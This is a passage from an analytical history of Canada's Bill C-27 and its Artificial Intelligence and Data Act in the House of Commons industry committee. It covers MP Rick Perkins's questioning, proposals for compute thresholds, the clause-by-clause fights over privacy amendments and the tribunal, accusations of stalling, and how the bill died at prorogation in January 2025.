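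Perkins replied that his problem with the original bill was that it left everything to regulation, and moved on to the high-impact list. But Curran had identified a real drawback of Perkins's approach, because the more Parliament fixes in a statute, the harder it is to change course when other countries choose different rules.

His premise was also becoming outdated. Régis had said two days earlier that the final text of the European Union's AI Act had come out the week before, although the EU had not yet adopted it. Amanda Craig of Microsoft cited a comparison by the law firm Osler listing 11 ways AIDA went further than the European act.

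Perkins found more agreement when he asked about the class for systems that moderate or rank online content. He asked whether it was "a backdoor way to do Bill C-11", the government's online streaming law. Curran said yes, though she was unsure whether the government intended it, and suggested dealing with online content in a separate bill on online harms. Meta had an obvious interest in that answer because its systems choose what its users see, as Curran confirmed to Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc. The amendments would have made companies manage the risks of such systems, which could have influenced what they showed people, but would not have let the government choose the posts.

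Perkins then returned to the example of his shellfish company and asked whether any AI would fall outside the general-purpose definition. Foster said the law should separate high-risk from low-risk uses, even for general-purpose systems. Craig agreed that the definition was broad and could bring low-risk tools under demanding rules. When Perkins asked whether Canada was acting too early, Foster said Parliament could create a flexible framework now and refer to international technical standards as they appeared.

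Garon was sceptical of the companies, which had said they supported regulation but objected to much of this bill and suggested changes to many other laws instead. He asked whether this was a clever way of saying they wanted no regulation, and Foster denied it.

### Computing power and the question of danger

Given an extra minute at the end of the 7 February meeting, Perkins said an earlier witness had told him privately that the bill lacked a way to regulate systems by how much computing power they used. The witness had raised this as a gap for a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Perkins asked whether INDU should add a clause letting the government adjust the rules on that basis over time.

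He did not name the witness, but Bengio had proposed a similar threshold two days before. Bengio wanted developers to register any system above 10²⁶ operations, the figure the United States was using, and the regulator to be able to change the test later. The transcript quotes him as saying operations "per second", but the American threshold was for the total number of operations used to train a model.

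John Weigelt, Microsoft Canada's national technology officer, advised against it. He said developers were making smaller language models more capable and open-source programmers were building very powerful ones, so the law should be based on what a model can do. He did not comment on AGI.

Weigelt was right that computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it. But a company can estimate how much computing power it will need before training starts, when there is no model for a regulator to test. That makes it a useful measure for anyone who, like Bengio, wants checks before training is finished. Bengio's plan also allowed for Weigelt's objection, since it used computing power only as a starting point.

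In December 2023, Perkins asked Wylie why Canada was trying to regulate computing power when nobody in the world had done so. He may have meant computing in general, because AIDA had no threshold for computing power. Wylie answered that investors were looking for the next place to put their money. Perkins later asked instead whether AIDA should have such a threshold, and whether the government should be able to adjust it without a new law. He usually opposed giving the government this kind of flexibility, though under his version Parliament would at least have known what the government could adjust.

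A week later Perkins asked Balsillie what would happen if companies made their AI models available for anyone to use, as Mark Zuckerberg had said Meta would do with its next generation. Balsillie replied that such models were only "sort of open", because they tied users to the company's tools. He was more worried about older algorithms that manipulate children or produce biased results. Perkins then suggested that legislating first brought no advantage, and Balsillie agreed that it brought none if the legislation was wrong.

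Balsillie had opened his testimony by calling the focus on existential risk "gaslighting" by industry, which he said distracted people from present harms such as mass surveillance and misinformation. This challenged Bengio's case for urgency, but Perkins did not ask about it. He spent much of his turn on Balsillie's removal as chair of a federal technology foundation, until a Liberal member objected and the committee chair told him to return to the bill, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 111* (2024). He had also not asked Bengio on 5 February how likely the worst outcomes were. It is therefore hard to tell from these exchanges whether Perkins thought advanced AI was a serious danger, or how soon it might become one.

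Perkins made his most alarming statement about AI much earlier, when answering a question after his November 2022 speech. According to the House of Commons record, he said that in a conflict in Azerbaijan AI had chosen "all the targets" and carried out the bombing "without any human intervention". He gave no date or source, but he was probably referring to the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh.

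If so, his claim was false. Azerbaijan relied heavily on armed drones, but human crews remotely operated its best-known model, the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, and decided when to fire. Azerbaijan also used the Israeli-made Harop, which circles over an area before diving into a target. The Harop can home in on radar signals by itself, or an operator can pick the target over a video link. Azerbaijan's artillery and ground troops also did much of the fighting.

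AIDA did not apply to the military, so weapons that can find their own targets were a poor example for a debate on the bill, though they are a reasonable worry.

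## Clause-by-clause review, the end of the bill and what followed, April 2024 to December 2026

INDU began clause-by-clause review on 8 April 2024 and worked through the bill in order. Members questioned department officials about each amendment, then voted on any change to it (a subamendment), on the amendment and finally on the clause. The committee had to finish every clause before it could send the bill back to the House.

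This order left AIDA until last. Clause 2 contained the entire new privacy law, and members had filed 156 amendments to it alone, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 116* (2024). The committee was still on clause 2 in the autumn, and it never voted on any clause of AIDA.

By Perkins's count, the government had filed 55 amendments to the bill, including the list of high-impact uses for AIDA that Champagne had sent in November 2023. Mark Schaan, the senior official at the table, also mentioned proposals to give AIDA a preamble. But every Conservative amendment that was debated concerned privacy.

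### Fifty minutes on a numeral

The first government amendment changed "the schedule" to "Schedule 1" in the opening lines of the privacy law. Members debated it for about 50 minutes.

Perkins asked why a schedule needed a number if the bill had only one. He suspected that the government was making room for Schedule 2, its list of high-impact AI systems. One official said the two were unrelated, and Schaan called the numbering a drafting convention. Schaan later conceded that if members rejected "Schedule 1", the AIDA list would probably lose its number too. Perkins was right that the numbering was connected to the AIDA list, but it didn't change what either schedule did.

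Perkins used the link to attack the class of systems that moderate or rank online content. He said Schedule 2 would allow the government "to moderate content Canadians can see online", and asked whether any country except China had such a law. Schaan replied that the schedule only listed the types of system the act would regulate. The chair, Joël Lightbound, kept telling Perkins to return to the numeral. Jennifer O'Connell, a Liberal, called the debate a filibuster and "embarrassing".

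The amendment passed 6 to 5. Brian Masse of the New Democrats voted against it with the four Conservatives, according to the minutes of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Masse had complained that the Department of Justice wanted the change but had sent nobody to explain it.

### The deputy minister's speech

A week later, at meeting 118, Perkins raised content moderation again in a motion about Simon Kennedy, the deputy minister of Champagne's department. Kennedy had spoken at a business breakfast held by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault in Toronto on 7 November 2023. According to the motion, he had discussed using Bill C-27 to combat online misinformation by moderating and prioritising what Canadians see on social media.

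Perkins feared that the high-impact list would let the government demand a platform's algorithms whenever it thought the platform's moderation was biased. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #118 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he attributes this reading to Kennedy.

Perkins's fear about access had some basis, because the commissioner was to have the power to test companies' systems. His claim on 8 April that the government could moderate content itself went beyond the bill's text. Still, the bill's indirect influence over what platforms showed people is more worrying if a deputy minister names misinformation as the target.

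The date of the speech also helped Perkins's case, because Kennedy spoke three weeks before the committee received the wording of the list.

The motion ordered both the draft and final versions of Kennedy's speaking notes. Turnbull, speaking for the Liberals, did not object but wanted the deadline to be "as soon as possible". Perkins preferred a specific date, and the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology settled on 1 May. The committee recorded no opposition to the motion. The Liberals thus agreed to a motion that stated Perkins's account of the speech as fact, but their agreement to produce the notes did not prove that account.

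### The Conservative privacy amendments

Brad Vis moved the first Conservative amendment, CPC-1, on 8 April. The bill already had a preamble, but it would not have become part of the new privacy law. CPC-1 would have given that law its own preamble, recognising privacy as a fundamental right and saying that the handling of personal data should respect minors' best interests. The Privacy Commissioner had asked for stronger wording on both points.

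CPC-1 also said that AI systems should uphold Canadian values in line with international human rights law. Schaan warned that this could confuse judges, because the privacy law was meant to apply to any technology. In answer to Perkins, he confirmed that the new preamble would guide the interpretation of the privacy law but not of AIDA. He also thought that companies might collect more data about children to work out their best interests. Turnbull supported the aim and promised different wording. The meeting ended without a vote on CPC-1.

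The parties cooperated better on CPC-7, another amendment from Vis, which defined "sensitive" personal information. The Bloc's Jean-Denis Garon proposed changes, and the parties worked on a compromise during a week away from Ottawa. Perkins presented it at the meeting recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #124 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The compromise listed kinds of information that "may" be sensitive and added location data to the list. The word "may" let the Privacy Commissioner decide that some financial data, for example, was not sensitive in a particular case. Perkins said he had consulted the current and former commissioners and that both were comfortable with the text. Turnbull also supported it.

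Perkins had worked on a compromise that made the privacy law easier for the government to accept, which is good evidence that blocking the bill was not his only aim.

### The privacy tribunal

The cooperation ended with CPC-9, an amendment Ryan Williams moved for the Conservatives. It would have removed the proposed privacy tribunal from the new privacy law.

Under the bill, the Privacy Commissioner would have investigated complaints and could have ordered a company to change its practices, but he could only have recommended a fine. The tribunal would have decided whether to impose one and heard appeals against his findings. The Conservatives thought this extra layer would cause delay and weaken the commissioner. Officials defended it because it kept the commissioner from both investigating a company and setting its penalty.

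Through a drafting mistake, CPC-9 also deleted the right of individuals to sue companies for damages over privacy violations, a right the Conservatives supported. On 27 May Perkins moved a subamendment to restore it without requiring the commissioner to find a violation first. He confirmed that he had left out this requirement on purpose, so that people who could afford a lawsuit would not have to wait for a long investigation.

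In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 125* (2024), Schaan gives several reasons against the change:

- Courts could receive a flood of weak claims, including class actions by people hoping for a payout.
- The commissioner and the courts could interpret the same law differently, leaving companies unsure what it required.
- People would have to pay to gather evidence that the commissioner could have compelled a company to produce.

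The objections to the subamendment were serious, but they did not show that Canada needed a tribunal. Masse suggested keeping the commissioner as the first step and leaving out the tribunal. Schaan confirmed that restoring part of the original text would preserve that step. Masse planned to move this change once the committee had dealt with Perkins's version.

The committee did not get that far. Turnbull questioned officials about the subamendment for about half an hour, then said he "won't let it" go forward. The opposition still had a one-vote majority, so the Liberals could not count on winning. Openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #126 for Industry, Science and Technology* records another Liberal, Chandra Arya, asking whether a tribunal would have resolved the privacy case over Meta and Cambridge Analytica faster than the courts. His question was relevant, which shows how hard it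 can be to tell scrutiny from a filibuster.

### What the chair meant by a "dead end"

Perkins's subamendment was still pending when INDU returned to the bill on 19 September 2024, but members spent the whole meeting, an hour and three-quarters, on other motions.

Michelle Rempel Garner, who had just joined the committee, proposed a study of a loan programme for young entrepreneurs, but members rejected the proposal 7 to 4. Everyone accepted Masse's proposal to study credit card fees. Perkins moved to invite Champagne to appear within 14 days, partly to discuss the bill, and the committee agreed. Perkins then asked for two meetings on a former department employee who had directed contracts to his own company. Members were still debating this request when time ran out.

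Lightbound was talking about scheduling, not declaring Bill C-27 dead, when he mentioned a "dead end" during the credit card debate. Garon had suggested using the credit card study to fill time if members needed a break to settle their differences over the bill. Lightbound agreed that it could "fill in the gaps when we are at a dead end" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 134*, 2024).

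Perkins was more pessimistic, saying the committee had reached an impasse on the tribunal and that the bill would be "stuck here for a long time" unless the government offered a compromise. He said the bill needed other significant changes too, but he did not mention AIDA, and his only example was the rule letting companies use personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest".

Masse wanted to resolve the tribunal dispute, send the privacy part to the Senate and decide later what to do about AI. The Conservatives had sought something close to this in their June 2023 motion to split the bill. Bernard Généreux, a Conservative, mentioned the idea favourably, and Garon said the Bloc had always wanted to split the bill.

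### Did the Conservatives stall the bill?

From the first day of clause-by-clause review, the Liberals and the Bloc had accused the Conservatives of stalling. On 8 April the committee unanimously adopted a work schedule, and minutes later Vis moved to add four meetings on Canada's weak productivity. Garon asked what the point was of agreeing on a plan and contradicting it five minutes later. In September Garon said Rempel Garner's motion would clog the committee's agenda for weeks.

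Perkins replied that the government had written such a poor bill that it needed 55 amendments of its own. He also said the Liberals had spent five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings filibustering CPC-9. That count looks too high, because the committee reached CPC-9 at meeting 124 in late May and had only two more regular meetings scheduled for the bill before it turned to another bill on 3 June. But his complaint had some basis, since Turnbull had promised not to let the subamendment through.

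The record of time lost does not favour either side consistently:

| Meeting | What used the time |
|---|---|
| 8 April | About 15 minutes on Vis's productivity motion, then about 50 on the numeral, mostly with Conservative questions |
| 27 May | About 20 minutes on Perkins's motion to summon witnesses in another study, then a long debate on his subamendment, led by Turnbull's questions |
| 19 September | The whole meeting on four motions, three of them Conservative |

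The other study concerned Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), a federal foundation that funded clean-technology companies and faced allegations of conflicts of interest. Perkins pursued it persistently, and two meetings after the September debate he won a 6 to 5 vote ordering documents about its funding. The committee returned to CPC-9 only after that vote, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Debate on the motion had already taken up part of the previous meeting. Lightbound opened meeting 136 by telling the officials he had little hope that anyone would ask them a question.

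All parties agreed to some of the delay when they accepted an April schedule that gave June to a competition bill from the New Democratic leader, Jagmeet Singh. Members also voted 11 to 0 to start the autumn with a three-hour hearing on SDTC, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #132 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The government had lost time earlier by taking more than four months to open the second reading debate and by sending its AIDA amendments two months into the committee's study.

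In May, the Liberals were at least as responsible as the Conservatives for slowing the review, because they delayed a vote they might have lost on an amendment. In September, the Conservatives probably slowed it more than any other party, as their motions kept INDU from discussing the bill. Neither party was stalling over AIDA, since the committee still had more than a hundred amendments to consider before reaching it.

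From late September, a dispute in the House over the government's refusal to hand over complete SDTC documents displaced nearly all government business. The Conservatives led the debate and said they would end it when the government produced the documents. The dispute did not stop INDU from meeting, so it cannot explain why the committee failed to finish. But even if it had finished, the House would have had little chance to pass the bill before the end of the year.

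### Prorogation and the 2025 election

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once his party had chosen a new leader. The Governor General prorogued Parliament the same day at his request. Prorogation ended the session and killed Bill C-27, though openparliament.ca still lists it as "In committee". Perkins had wanted to protect the bill's privacy reforms from a fight over AI, but a fight over privacy held them up, and they died with AIDA.

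Perkins lost South Shore—St. Margarets to the Liberal Jessica Fancy in the general election of 28 April 2025. The Liberals stayed in power under Mark Carney, so the Conservatives never had to write an alternative to AIDA in government.

### Canadian AI policy after AIDA

In May 2025 Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. Solomon said the following month that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus more on the economic benefits of AI. He did not rule out reusing parts of Bill C-27 but said the government had to re-examine it. That autumn he set up a task force to advise on a new national AI strategy.

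This change brought the Liberals closer to Perkins's view that Canada gained nothing by regulating first, but it did not meet his separate demand that the statute itself set out the main rules.

In September 2024, Rempel Garner introduced a private member's bill, C-412, which would have given online platforms duties to protect children and made it a crime to share fake intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones. She brought the proposals back in the next Parliament. They dealt with specific harms and left out most of what AIDA would have covered, such as AI used in hiring or lending. The bill was her own initiative, and it does not show what Perkins would have put in a general AI law.

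By late 2026 INDU had begun a new study of AI. Parliament reused the number C-27 that year for a bill on a self-government agreement with the Tlegohli Got'ine, an Indigenous government in the Northwest Territories.
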